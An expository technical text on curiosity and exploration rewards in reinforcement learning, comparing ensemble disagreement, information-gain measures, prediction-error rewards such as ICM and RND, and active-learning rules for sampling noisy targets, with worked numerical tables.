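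Some of that extra attention is justified, because the mean of a noisier target takes more readings to learn. Linke and colleagues cite a result that, to estimate the means of several fixed noisy targets accurately, an agent should sample each target in proportion to its variance. If two sensors have noise variances of 1 and 4, then 100 readings of the first and 400 of the second give each estimated mean an expected squared error of 0.01. Total predictive variance is therefore useful for dividing up a fixed number of readings, but as a reward it keeps encouraging the agent to sample even after the means are well learned.

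Linke and colleagues did not test the variance of the readings by itself as a reward, because a constant sensor's readings have no variance. The reward would then be zero even if the learner's estimate were still far from the true value.

### The first tests of disagreement

In 2019 Pathak and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, to test whether disagreement between networks fades when outcomes are random. Each trial began with an image of a 0 or a 1. A 0 always led to another 0, but a 1 led to a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. After enough trials, disagreement fell almost to zero for both starting digits because the networks converged on the same average image. A reward based on prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, since the average image never matches the digit that appears.

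They also placed an agent in a simulated maze with a television whose channel it could change. Rewarding disagreement worked about as well as rewarding prediction error without the television, and better with it. Rewarding the variance of the members' prediction errors did much worse. If the true value is 0 and two members predict −1 and +1, their errors are the same size, so the variance of those sizes is 0 even though the members disagree.

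On a real robot arm, the agent trained with disagreement touched unfamiliar objects in about 67 per cent of its actions, compared with 17 per cent for random actions and 1 per cent for a curiosity reward based on prediction error. The evaluation covered only 80 actions for each agent. The two trained agents also learned in different ways, so the result supports the method as a whole rather than the disagreement reward alone. Because disagreement doesn't depend on the next state, Pathak and colleagues could calculate directly how a change of action would alter the reward, while the prediction-error agent had to learn by trial and error.

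### Members that agree and are wrong

Low disagreement means only that the members make similar predictions, which can happen by chance when there are few members. If their predictions are independent draws from a Gaussian belief, the variance between two of them falls below a tenth of the true variance about 25 per cent of the time. With five members, this happens about 2 per cent of the time.

Adding members to the ensemble doesn't help if they all have the same bias. Suppose every member fits a straight line to data from the curve y = x², with x between 0 and 1. With plenty of data, they all settle on nearly the same line, which predicts 2.8 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. The members barely disagree there, so the agent gets almost no reward for visiting that point. More flexible networks can also agree on a wrong prediction if they extrapolate in the same way. Pathak and colleagues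 expect the members to agree on unseen states that resemble familiar ones. This saves the agent from trying every door in a building, but it may also cause the agent to skip a door that works differently.

Learners trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong estimate. Suppose several learners with α = 0.1 start with different estimates of the noisy sensor, spread with a variance of 1, and then receive the same readings. Each update shrinks the differences between their estimates by a tenth, so after 50 readings the variance between them is about 0.00003. Their common estimate still has an expected squared error of 0.053, because they have all followed the same noise. Bootstrap samples reduce this problem by giving the learners different errors, but they don't help with a drifting sensor that the agent has stopped reading. After 100 steps the expected squared error has grown by 10,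 but the disagreement hasn't changed because no learner has received new data.

Furutanpey and Dustdar found almost no disagreement in their agent, which trains five prediction heads (separate outputs that each estimate future reward) towards shared targets. The disagreement between heads was only about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ in their two test environments. They conclude that this disagreement underestimates information gain, and their agent's exploration reward instead comes from counts of how often it has tried each action in each situation. Because the heads predict future reward rather than the next state, the result doesn't mean that every ensemble collapses in this way.

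### Plan2Explore

An agent receives a prediction-error reward only after it has visited a place, when the place is already less new. Sekar and colleagues designed Plan2Explore (2020) to find disagreement among predictions before the visit. The agent trains a world model, a network that compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how that state will change. Five small networks also predict features of the next image, and the variance of their predictions is the reward.

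Plan2Explore trains its behaviour on imagined sequences of actions, as does the planner that Caron and colleagues later built, but its only reward is the disagreement between predictions at each imagined step. It then acts in the real environment, adds the new data and repeats the cycle. After exploration, the designer supplies a task reward and the agent learns the task, again mostly in imagination. In 2020 Sekar and colleagues reported that Plan2Explore outperformed earlier self-supervised methods on 20 control tasks and almost matched an agent that had received task rewards throughout.

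They justify disagreement as an approximation to information gain, starting from the same difference of entropies that Caron and colleagues estimate. The ensemble members all use the same fixed noise variance, so the average entropy of their individual predictions is constant. Maximising information gain then means maximising the entropy of the pooled prediction. That entropy has no closed form, so they use the variance of the members' means instead.

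The substitution ignores the noise variance. The Gaussian formula for information gain divides the variance of the belief by that of the noise, so a disagreement of 0.08 gives 0.04 nats if the noise variance is 1, but 1.10 nats if it is 0.01. Plan2Explore gives the same reward in both cases. It also scores each imagined step separately, so an agent can plan to visit one uncertain junction fifteen times and receive the full reward each time.

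### Conditional Information Gain

In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) address both problems with a reward called Conditional Information Gain. They start from the information that a whole planned path would provide about the environment, which is the sum of what each step would add to the existing data and the earlier steps. Computing this exactly would require full beliefs over a neural network's weights, so they approximate it with an ensemble of five members. Their agent had the best average score across twelve tasks, though not the best on every task.

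#### The disagreement kernel

At each step of an imagined path, the agent records how far each member's prediction lies from the ensemble average. It then compares every pair of steps:

K(j, t) = average over members of (deviation at step j) × (deviation at step t)

If predictions are lists of numbers, the agent multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The resulting table of values is the disagreement kernel, K. When j and t are the same step, K is, up to a constant factor, that step's ordinary ensemble disagreement, which Plan2Explore rewards. When they are different steps, K is large if the members that predict high values at one step also do so at the other.

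In an ensemble of four members, each member predicts a single number at each step. At steps 1 and 2, members A and B predict 1 above the average, while C and D predict 1 below it. At step 3, A and C predict 1 above the average, while B and D predict 1 below it. The disagreement is 1 at every step. K is also 1 between steps 1 and 2, because an outcome that favours A and B at step 1 would also favour them at step 2. K is 0 between step 3 and either earlier step, because knowing which pair was right earlier doesn't help predict step 3.

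#### From the kernel to a reward for each step

Joseph and colleagues add a noise term to each diagonal entry of the kernel, equal to the noise variance of one predicted number multiplied by how many numbers are predicted. The path's score is the logarithm of the resulting matrix's determinant. For two steps, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus K(1, 2) squared, so it is smaller when the steps repeat each other. If the noise term is 0.1, a path with steps 1 and 2 has a determinant of 1.1 × 1.1 − 1 = 0.21, while a path with steps 1 and 3 has a determinant of 1.1 × 1.1 − 0 = 1.21. Plan2Explore would give both paths the same total reward.

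The log-determinant splits exactly into one reward for each step:

reward = ln(disagreement + noise term − part covered by earlier steps)

For the second step of a path, the covered part is K(1, 2)² ÷ (K(1, 1) + noise term). In the example, that is 1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.909. Longer paths need matrix algebra to avoid subtracting the same overlap twice.

| Step | Disagreement | Covered by earlier steps | CIG reward | Gaussian information gain (nats) |
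|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.095 | 1.20 |
| 2, same split | 1 | 0.909 | −1.656 | 0.32 |
| 3, new split | 1 | 0 | 0.095 | 1.20 |

For a single predicted number, the last column is half the difference between the CIG reward and ln 0.1, which is the reward for a step with nothing left to learn. This equals the information gain from the Gaussian formula if the agent updates its belief after each step. The belief starts with a variance of 1, and a reading with a noise variance of 0.1 reduces it to 0.091, so a second reading that depends on the same unknown gives ½ ln(1 + 0.91) = 0.32 nats. Subtracting a constant and halving don't change which of two equally long paths is better, so the agent can use the CIG reward as it is.

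#### The limit set by the number of members

The three gains in the table add up to 2.72 nats, but four equally likely members can supply at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, because the agent has nothing more to learn from the ensemble once the agent knows which member is right. With five members, the limit is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The approximation can exceed the limit because it replaces the separate members with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, as if models between them were also possible. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that this overestimates entropy where members strongly disagree, and they expect it to cause too much exploration.

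If predictions contain hundreds of numbers, a single observation may be enough to identify one ensemble member as the best, which leaves no reward for later steps. The Gaussian version has a related problem if it keeps the covariance between every pair of predicted numbers. Because the members' deviations from their mean sum to zero, M members can differ in at most M − 1 independent directions over the whole path. Five members can therefore differ in at most four directions over an imagined path of 15 steps.

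Joseph and colleagues avoid this by keeping one number for each pair of steps, as in the kernel above. The new limit is the number of steps or (M − 1) times the number of predicted values, whichever is smaller. With five members and 200 predicted values, that product is 800, so all 15 steps can contribute. However, the score is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on information gain, and it misses some repetition. For example, if A and B predict a higher elbow angle than C and D at step 1 and a higher wrist angle at step 2, K between the steps is zero because the deviations are in different entries. CIG therefore counts the second step as new, even though the members are split in the same way.

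The agent still has only five models after this change. They all train on the same data and differ only in their starting weights, so they can still agree on a wrong prediction. If they do, the kernel is near zero and the CIG reward is as low as in a well-explored region.

#### The noise term

Because the ensemble members don't predict their own noise, the agent estimates it from the average squared difference between the ensemble's mean prediction and the actual outcome in the training data. This estimate also includes errors that the members share, so it tends to be too high. Joseph and colleagues consider an overestimate safer than an underestimate, because it weakens the subtraction for earlier steps.

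The subtraction matters mainly where disagreement is large compared with noise. In the example, repeating the first step lowers the reward by 1.75. If the disagreement were 0.01 instead of 1, repeating the step would lower the reward by only 0.008. Late in training on one maze task, earlier steps accounted for 10 to 25 per cent of the disagreement at the edge of the explored area and almost none in familiar places.

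Plan2Explore doesn't compare disagreement with noise. CIG does so only partly, because it uses one noise estimate for the whole environment. If the noise variance is 1 in one room and 0.01 in another, a first step with a disagreement of 0.08 earns the same reward in both, although it provides nearly 30 times as much information in the less noisy room.

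## Expected error, which rewards predictions that keep missing

An agent can reward itself for poor predictions using any learner, even one without beliefs or an ensemble. After each reading, it can use the absolute value or the square of its prediction error as the reward. Errors of +2 and −2 both give an absolute error of 2 and a squared error of 4. However, noise in the reading raises both rewards, just as ignorance does.

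### Noise, bias and estimation variance

If the noise in a reading is independent of the learner's estimate, the expected squared error is a sum:

expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + estimation variance

If many copies of the learner each took their own noisy readings from the same kind of sensor, bias would be the gap between the true mean and the average of their estimates, and estimation variance would be the spread of the estimates around that average. The sum of bias² and estimation variance is the average squared gap between estimate and true mean. The agent has to reduce this sum, but it can observe only the total of bias², estimation variance and noise.

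Suppose a sensor has a mean of 0 and a noise variance of 1, and a learner with α = 0.1 starts with an estimate of 5:

| Readings so far | Noise variance | Bias² | Estimation variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 26 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.04 | 0.05 | 4.09 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.0007 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

Learning removes almost all the bias. The estimation variance stays at 0.05 while α is 0.1, though a smaller step size would lower it. No learner can reduce the noise term. With squared error as its reward, the agent receives 1.05 per reading here on average, for as long as it stays. Absolute error doesn't split into a sum like this, but it has the same weakness. With Gaussian noise, it averages 0.80 even when the estimate is correct.

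Linke and colleagues point out that weight change is the absolute error multiplied by the step size α. A smaller step size on noise therefore lowers weight change but leaves absolute error high.

Some bias also remains after learning, because the learner may be unable to represent the true function. The straight line fitted earlier to y = x² stays 0.167 too low at x = 1, however much data the learner collects between 0 and 1.

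### Averaging before removing the sign

Linke and colleagues define expected error as the absolute value of a running average of signed errors, with smoothing rate β. The order matters, because errors with opposite signs cancel only if the agent averages them before it takes the absolute value. Here are two sequences of errors with β = 0.1 and averages that start at 0:

| Reading | Alternating errors | Expected error | One-sided errors | Expected error | Average squared error, either sequence |
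|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.10 | +1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.01 | +1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.09 | +1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.02 | +1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| After many | ±1 | 0.05 | +1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One-sided errors arise when a learner lags behind a moving target. If a sensor rises by 0.1 between readings and α is 0.1, each update corrects a tenth of the error, so the estimate keeps pace only once the error reaches 1. If α is 0.5, the estimate keeps pace at an error of 0.2. The slower learner therefore has five times the expected error for the same sensor, although both learners need its readings equally.

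Each update moves the estimate by α times the error, so the signed errors over any stretch of readings add up to the estimate's net movement divided by α. On a noisy sensor, the estimate keeps returning to the same value, so the sum stays small. Weight change includes every movement, even those that cancel out in the sum.

#### When a better learner makes the signal worse

On the drifting sensor from the four-sensor example, the lag changes sign from time to time, so the cancellation is only partial. The table gives the average rewards, once they have settled, for an agent that reads one sensor at every step with β = 0.1:

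| Learner | Squared error, drifting | Squared error, noisy | Expected error, drifting | Expected error, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 on both | 0.53 | 1.05 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| α = 0.5 on both | 0.13 | 1.33 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| α = 0.5 on drifting, near 0 on noisy | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Squared error gives the noisy sensor a larger reward than the drifting sensor in every row. Expected error gives the drifting sensor the larger reward in the first two rows, by a wide margin when the learner is slow. In the last row, which approximates a self-adjusting learner (Linke and colleagues used one that caps α at 0.5), expected error gives the noisy sensor the larger reward.

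This learner follows the drifting sensor closely, so there is little lag to reward. On the noisy sensor its estimate stays still, and its errors are pure noise. Their true average is 0, but a running average with a limited memory never settles at 0, and taking the absolute value makes the remainder positive. The errors of a learner with α = 0.5 cancel more because it overreacts. An error of +1 pushes its estimate too high, which makes the next error more likely to be negative.

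Linke and colleagues saw the same failure with self-adjusting learners. Expected error did not favour the drifting sensor at any smoothing rate they tried.

### Unexpected Demon Error

Adam White, Joseph Modayil and Richard Sutton proposed a normalised version, Unexpected Demon Error (UDE), in 2014. A "demon" is one of many prediction learners that run side by side on a robot. White (2015), in *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, gives the formula:

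UDE = |running average of errors| ÷ (standard deviation of errors + a tiny constant)

The running average covers recent errors, while the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) covers the learner's whole history. UDE is high when recent errors fall mostly on one side of zero, so that their average is large compared with the standard deviation. It falls again when the learner corrects its estimate, or when the errors stay large long enough to raise the standard deviation.

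Unlike expected error, UDE is independent of units because it is divided by the standard deviation. White values this because it lets an agent compare learners that predict very different quantities. But the division also hides how large the errors are, which can matter. If one sensor's errors are 100 times as large as another's but otherwise follow the same pattern, the two have equal UDE, yet the first contributes 10,000 times as much to the total squared error. A designer who wants to minimise that total needs a reward that also accounts for the size of the errors.

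In the last row of the table above, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.37 on the drifting sensor and 1 on the noisy one. Dividing by these gives a UDE of 0.30 and 0.18, so the drifting sensor is again higher. The division removes the effect of the errors' size, so UDE reflects how much successive errors share a sign.

When Linke and colleagues paired UDE with self-adjusting learners, it also favoured the drifting sensor. They call this result perhaps a bit accidental, because the sensor's long-run variance looks small at first and takes many steps to grow. The settled values suggest, however, that the advantage can last beyond that early period.

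#### Versions of the formula

Linke and colleagues give White's formula in their list of rewards, but in their discussion they describe the divisor as the standard deviation of the target. The two divisors differ greatly on a drifting sensor, whose readings vary widely even when the learner follows them closely. If the readings have had a standard deviation of 10, dividing by it lowers the reward from 0.30 to 0.01, well below the noisy sensor's 0.18. The version to implement divides by the standard deviation of the errors.

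*Parameter Screening for Curious Reinforcement Learner Motivated by Unexpected Error* (Ady and Pilarski, 2017) omits the absolute value from UDE. One of the three actions in its test returns a value that slowly rises and falls in a wave. When the wave falls, a learner that lags behind it predicts too high and gets a negative reward, although it has as much to learn as when the wave rises.

Their running average also corrects for starting at 0. With β = 0.1, the newest error has a weight of 1 on the first reading, 0.53 on the second and 0.37 on the third, approaching 0.1 after that. This makes the signal respond sooner, but an unlucky first error counts in full.

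#### A heavier robot

White tested UDE on a small wheeled robot with two prediction learners. One predicted how soon the robot would bump into something if it drove forward, and the other predicted how much battery current it would draw if it turned on the spot. Every 120 steps, the robot compared the two learners' UDE values. If the learner for the behaviour it was not currently performing had a UDE of at least 0.2, the robot switched to that behaviour. Otherwise it picked one of the two behaviours at random.

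After both values had settled, White put a five-pound weight on the robot. The UDE for the battery prediction rose sharply the next time the robot turned, while the UDE for bumping barely changed. The robot kept turning until its battery prediction improved, then went back to its usual mix of driving and turning. In the run that White plots, a second, shorter burst of turning followed when the robot met a situation where its prediction was still wrong.

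White calls this a limited form of curiosity. The robot followed a fixed rule and did not learn to maximise UDE, so it could respond to a large error only after it had encountered one by chance.

### Curiosity from model error

Linke and colleagues trace the use of absolute error as a reward to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. That same year, Schmidhuber proposed to deal with noise by rewarding the agent only where outcomes are hard to predict but learnable. That idea led to rewards for falling error instead of high error.

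Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later defined surprise by comparing the actual error with the error the agent had predicted. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) cites Oudeyer and Kaplan's broader requirement that an intrinsic reward should come from comparing pieces of information, whatever they mean. Comparing errors meets this requirement because it works the same way for a camera and a thermometer.

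To use this definition, the agent needs another learner that predicts the size of its errors. The agent can then divide its actual absolute error by the predicted one. This ratio averages 1 on any sensor whose error size is predicted correctly, including a noisy one with a predicted error of 0.80, so noise alone gives no sensor an advantage. If a sensor's noise suddenly doubles, the average ratio rises to 2, then returns to 1 as the learner corrects its prediction. The average signed error changes much less, because the larger positive and negative errors still tend to cancel.

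### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Camera images make prediction error harder to use, since most pixels have nothing to do with what the agent is doing. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where every leaf will be, so an agent rewarded for errors in pixels would watch the leaves indefinitely. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) measures error in learned features instead. It has these parts:

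- An encoder turns four consecutive video frames into 288 numbers, the features.
- An inverse model looks at the features before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took.
- A forward model looks at the features before the action, and at the action itself, and predicts the features afterwards.

The reward is half the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, multiplied by a scaling factor. The encoder is trained to reduce the inverse model's errors. Leaves don't help the inverse model identify the agent's action, so this training doesn't encourage the encoder to represent them. If the encoder doesn't represent them, their movement adds nothing to the reward.

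Pathak and colleagues want the features to include whatever the agent controls and anything that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. But the encoder is trained only to help infer the agent's action. An approaching vehicle may matter a great deal but give no clue to what the agent just did, so the encoder may leave it out. The encoder may also keep noise that the agent triggers. If the agent tosses a coin, a change of face shows that it chose to toss, so the features are likely to include the face, which the forward model can't predict.

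In 2017 an agent with ICM as its only reward got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes a 2018 comparison of feature spaces on Atari games by Burda and colleagues. Prediction errors in raw pixels were difficult to use. Features from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild images) summarised the image well but could keep many irrelevant details. According to the 2025 paper, inverse-model features are the best option for keeping what matters to the agent.

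### Random Network Distillation

Random Network Distillation (RND), which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, predicts the output of a neural network with fixed random weights rather than the future. The fixed network converts each observation into a list of numbers. A second network trains to produce the same list from the same observation, and the reward is the squared difference between the two lists. The difference tends to be small for observations like those the agent has often seen, and larger for unfamiliar ones.

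RND's fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the noise term in the error decomposition is zero. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. A model that predicts the next toss does best by predicting 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25. RND computes its error after the face appears, and the trained network can learn the fixed network's output for each face, so the error can fall to zero. This protection against noise weakens if every noisy observation looks new, as with television static, or if the trained network is too limited to copy the fixed one.

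The choice of what to predict also determines which changes an agent can notice:

| Event | Next-image error in pixels | ICM | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves move in a breeze | Stays high | Can be low, if the features leave out the leaves | Falls if the trained network generalises across leaf positions |
| The agent tosses a coin whose faces it knows | Stays high | Stays high if the features include the face | Falls towards zero |
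| A door now leads to a different familiar room | Rises until the model relearns the door | Rises if the features distinguish the rooms | Stays low |

ICM and RND both square their errors, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel as they do in expected error. A signed average needs repeated errors from the same situation. Linke and colleagues can keep one average per sensor, but an agent that navigates using images rarely sees exactly the same situation twice.

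### Finding the task before the noise

Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent can often use an error-like reward safely even though noise inflates it. Ideally, they would reward the KL divergence between the true probabilities of the next state and the model's probabilities, which falls to zero as the model improves. The agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so they use Shannon surprise instead:

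average Shannon surprise = KL(true || model) + entropy of the true outcomes

The entropy plays the same role as the noise variance in squared error. Once the model is correct, only the entropy is left in the bonus, so the agent gets the largest bonus where outcomes are noisiest. Achiam and Sastry reply that the bonus is mostly useful long before the model is correct, and that the agent should not start seeking noise as long as it finds the task reward first.

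Their experiments fit this argument but hardly test it. Every task had a reward to find. Shannon surprise did well on all five control tasks, where an agent without a bonus had a median score of zero. Compared with VIME, it learned one task faster, had a lower median score on another and did about as well on the hardest. But the current state and action fully determined the next state on these tasks, so the agent had no noise to seek. The Atari games had some randomness, because each action repeated for a random number of frames, but this happened throughout a game and so gave an agent little reason to prefer one place over another.

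The argument doesn't apply without a task reward, because the agent has nothing to find before the model converges. Joseph and colleagues trained agents without a task reward in simulated grid worlds with a noisy distractor, and agents using ICM or RND almost never completed the tasks.

Noise can also dominate the bonus before the model has learned much. Suppose an agent starts in a hall with a noisy screen, where the noise variance is 1, and a door to unexplored rooms, where the squared error starts at 0.5. If the bonus is squared error, the agent gets more of it from the screen at the first step. Watching the screen can never bring that bonus below 1, so the agent has no reason to try the door. Achiam and Sastry's condition concerns the whole model, but an agent chooses between the places within its reach, so one very noisy source nearby is enough to keep it there.

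The size of the bonus matters even after the agent finds the task reward. If the task gives a reward of 1 every 50 steps, it averages 0.02 per step. With a bonus weight of 0.05, the screen gives 0.05 per step, so the agent gets more reward by leaving the task for the screen. Achiam and Sastry reduce this risk by shrinking the weight whenever the average bonus would exceed a set level, which was 0.001 per step on four of the five control tasks. At that level, the task would give more reward than the screen. This scaling cannot help an agent without a task reward, because shrinking every bonus by the same factor still leaves the screen with a larger bonus than the door.

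## How the three signals rank the same choices

The agents in the last three sections differ in their learners as well as their rewards, so their results don't show how much the reward alone matters. Suppose instead that several agents with different rewards share the same beliefs and can choose between the same four actions. Each action returns a noisy reading of its own fixed mean. The agents hold a Gaussian belief about each mean and know how noisy each action's readings are.

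### Four actions

The actions are hypothetical, and the figures are calculated from the formulas already given, not results from a published experiment. The other tables below are calculations of the same kind. Bold marks the highest value in each column.

| Action | Belief variance | Noise variance | Information gain (nats) | Disagreement | Expected squared error | Reduction in estimation error |
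|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.347 | 1 | 2 | **0.5** |
| B | 0.01 | 200 | 0.000025 | 0.01 | **200.01** | 0.0000005 |
| C | 4 | 100 | 0.020 | **4** | 104 | 0.154 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.01 | **1.629** | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.240 |

Disagreement here is measured across an ideal ensemble whose members are drawn from the belief, so it equals the belief variance. The expected squared error equals the total predictive variance.

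The last column shows how much one reading should improve the estimate. The belief variance is the squared gap that the agent expects between its estimate and the true mean. A reading lowers that variance, and the drop is

reduction = (belief variance)² ÷ (belief variance + noise variance)

Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996) proposed choosing data this way in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*. Their learner estimates what its variance would be after each possible query, averages that over a set of reference points, and makes the query with the lowest average. With four separate means, that is the query that reduces variance the most, which is A.

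The reduction is the belief variance multiplied by the fraction of it that one reading removes. A reading of A removes half of a variance of 1, a reading of D removes 96 per cent of 0.25, a reading of C removes about 4 per cent of 4, and a reading of B removes 0.005 per cent of 0.01.

Information gain depends only on the fraction, so an agent rewarded for it picks D. Disagreement depends only on the amount, so an agent rewarded for it picks C, where it knows least, although one reading of A or D would reduce the error more. Squared error includes the noise, so an agent rewarded for it picks B, where it has almost nothing to learn.

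An agent rewarded for the signed version of expected error would also start with B. If its running average starts at 0 and the smoothing rate β is 0.1, the first reward is a tenth of the absolute error, which averages 1.13 for B, 0.81 for C, 0.11 for A and 0.04 for D.

The four columns disagree only because the noise varies between actions. If every action had a noise variance of 1, all four quantities would rise with the belief variance, and C would rank first in every column. *Hierarchical-Hyperplane Kernels for Actively Learning Gaussian Process Models of Nonstationary Systems* (2023) uses this to simplify its calculations. Its learner aims to query the point with the highest information gain. Because the noise is the same everywhere, this is also the point where its overall prediction has the highest entropy, so the learner can use that entropy instead. If sensors are equally noisy, a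 designer can choose the next reading with whichever of these quantities takes the least computation.

### A hundred readings

One poor choice would matter little if the agent soon moved on, so suppose each agent takes 100 readings, always chooses the action with the highest value of its own signal, and updates its belief after every reading. The four belief variances initially total 5.26, and the largest is 4.

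| Signal the agent follows | Readings of A, B, C, D | Sum of the four errors | Largest error | Total information gained (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 41, 0, 17, 42 | 2.41 | 2.38 | **5.61** |
| Disagreement | 1, 0, 99, 0 | 1.57 | **0.81** | 1.15 |
| Expected squared error | 0, 100, 0, 0 | 5.26 | 4.00 | 0.002 |
| Reduction in estimation error | 10, 0, 89, 1 | **0.99** | 0.88 | 3.59 |

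The agent that follows information gain learns the most in nats but has the second-largest total error. It reads D 42 times, although one reading brings the error there below 0.01. Halving a variance gains the same number of nats whether the variance is 0.0002 or 4, so the agent keeps refining a nearly perfect estimate of D while its error on C remains above 2.

Following disagreement gives the smallest maximum error, because the agent always works on the mean it knows least about. But it never reads D, where a single reading would have reduced the total by 0.24. The agent that follows squared error never leaves B, because its reward there cannot fall below 200 and the reward at C, the best alternative, is only 104.

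### What the signals pay after many readings

B also shows that the signals fade differently. To see how, take a single action with a fixed mean and a noise variance of v, and suppose that the agent starts with a flat prior, which treats every possible mean as equally plausible. After n readings, the agent's estimate is their average and its belief variance is v/n. Putting this into the formulas gives the expected payment for the next reading:

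- Bayesian surprise: ½ ln(1 + 1/n), or about 1/(2n)
- disagreement: v/n
- squared error: v(1 + 1/n)
- reduction in estimation error: v ÷ (n(n + 1)), or about v/n²

The noise cancels out of Bayesian surprise. The next reading lowers the belief variance from v/n to v/(n + 1), and the ratio between those is the same whatever v is. After 100 readings the signals stand as follows:

| Signal after 100 readings | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 100 |
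|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise (nats) | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Disagreement | 0.01 | 1 |
| Squared error | 1.01 | 101 |
| Expected error, β = 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Reduction in estimation error | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Squared error and expected error hardly change after this.

Surprise and disagreement fade more slowly than the benefit of reading. Between the hundredth reading and the thousandth, both fall to a tenth of their value, while the reduction in estimation error falls to a hundredth. An agent rewarded for surprise or disagreement therefore still has some reason to stay when further readings are almost useless.

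These figures assume that the agent knows the noise variance. If it underestimates the noise, its surprise can be far larger.

### When a noisy target deserves more readings

After 100 readings of each action in the last table, Bayesian surprise ranks the two actions equally. But the agent's estimate of the noisier action's mean has 100 times the expected squared error of the other estimate, and another reading would reduce that error by 100 times as much. If the aim is accuracy, the agent should sample the noisier action more often.

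How much more depends on how the designer combines the errors. *Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Antos, Grover and Szepesvári, 2009; first published in 2008) uses the largest error as the measure. In its example, a factory checks the condition of several machines by testing their products, and a test may destroy the product. Each machine's error is its noise variance divided by its number of tests. The largest error is as small as possible when all the errors are equal, so the factory has to test each machine in proportion to its variance.

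They justify the worst-case measure by supposing that someone will later ask for the mean of one machine, and that the factory doesn't know which. Preparing for the worst way of picking that machine means minimising the largest error.

If the designer instead wants to minimize the sum of the errors, the agent should make v/n² equal across targets, because one more reading of a target reduces its error by about that amount. The number of readings for each target is then proportional to its standard deviation, √v. Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, trace this rule to Neyman in 1934.

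Take two fixed means with noise variances of 1 and 9, a flat prior and 100 readings. An agent that always follows the highest value of its signal splits them like this:

| Signal the agent follows | Split | Error on each mean | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise, as expected beforehand | 50 / 50 | 0.02 and 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Disagreement | 10 / 90 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.10** |
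| Reduction in estimation error | 25 / 75 | 0.04 and 0.12 | **0.16** | 0.12 |
| Expected squared error | 1 / 99 | 1.00 and 0.09 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

Disagreement gives a reward of v/n, so the agent keeps reading whichever target has the larger v/n. This leads to the split that Antos and colleagues recommend, with readings in proportion to variance. For any number of fixed targets, though, that split gives the same sum of errors as reading them all equally.

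Aznag and colleagues cover both goals with one formula. They raise each error to a power p, add the results and take the p-th root. A p of 1 gives the plain sum, and as p grows, the largest error increasingly dominates. The best number of readings for each target is proportional to

(standard deviation)^(2p ÷ (p + 1))

The exponent is 1 when p is 1 and approaches 2 as p grows, which gives the two rules above. With p = 2, the split in the example is about 19 to 81. An exponent of 0 would produce the equal split of the agent that follows surprise, but 0 is outside the range from 1 to 2.

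### Learning how noisy each target is

A real agent usually has to estimate the noise variances from the same readings it uses for the means. Antos and colleagues point out that this causes a problem for the obvious method, which is to take the next reading wherever the estimated variance divided by the number of readings is highest. If the first few readings of a target happen to lie close together, the agent underestimates the noise and stops reading that target, so it doesn't get the data that would correct the mistake.

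Their algorithm follows the same rule, but after n readings it forces another reading of any target that has had fewer than about √n. After 10,000 readings, every target has had at least about 100. They prove that the extra error, compared with an agent that knows the variances, shrinks roughly as n^(−3/2). The best possible error shrinks as 1/n, so the extra error as a fraction of it halves each time the number of readings quadruples.

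This adaptive sampling can need many readings before it outperforms equal sampling. In one experiment, Antos and colleagues used two targets that return 1 with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 and return 0 otherwise. The variances are 0.16 and 0.09, so the ideal split of readings is 64% to 36%. Equal sampling did better for about the first 1,700 readings. An agent limited to a few hundred readings of targets like these would do better to sample them equally.

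Aznag and colleagues replace forced readings with an upper confidence bound, a value that the true standard deviation is unlikely to exceed. A target with few readings has a high bound, so the agent returns to it without a separate rule. Their guarantees are much stronger for the sum of the errors than for the largest error, and the example with variances of 1 and 9 shows why. Moving five readings from the noisier target to the other raises the sum 1.2 per cent above its minimum and the largest error 5.9 per cent above its own. Moving half as many reduces the excess in the sum to about a quarter, but the excess in the largest error only to about half.

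No method can avoid this excess error entirely. Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2026), in *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation*, prove a lower limit on the relative excess in the largest error when the learner doesn't know the variances. The limit falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of readings, and it also depends on how clearly a change in variance shows up in the data. Suppose one target returns 1,000 with a probability of 0.0001 and otherwise 0, while another does so with a probability of 0.0002. Their variances are about 100 and 200, but 100 readings of either will almost certainly all be 0.

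### Choosing the goal first

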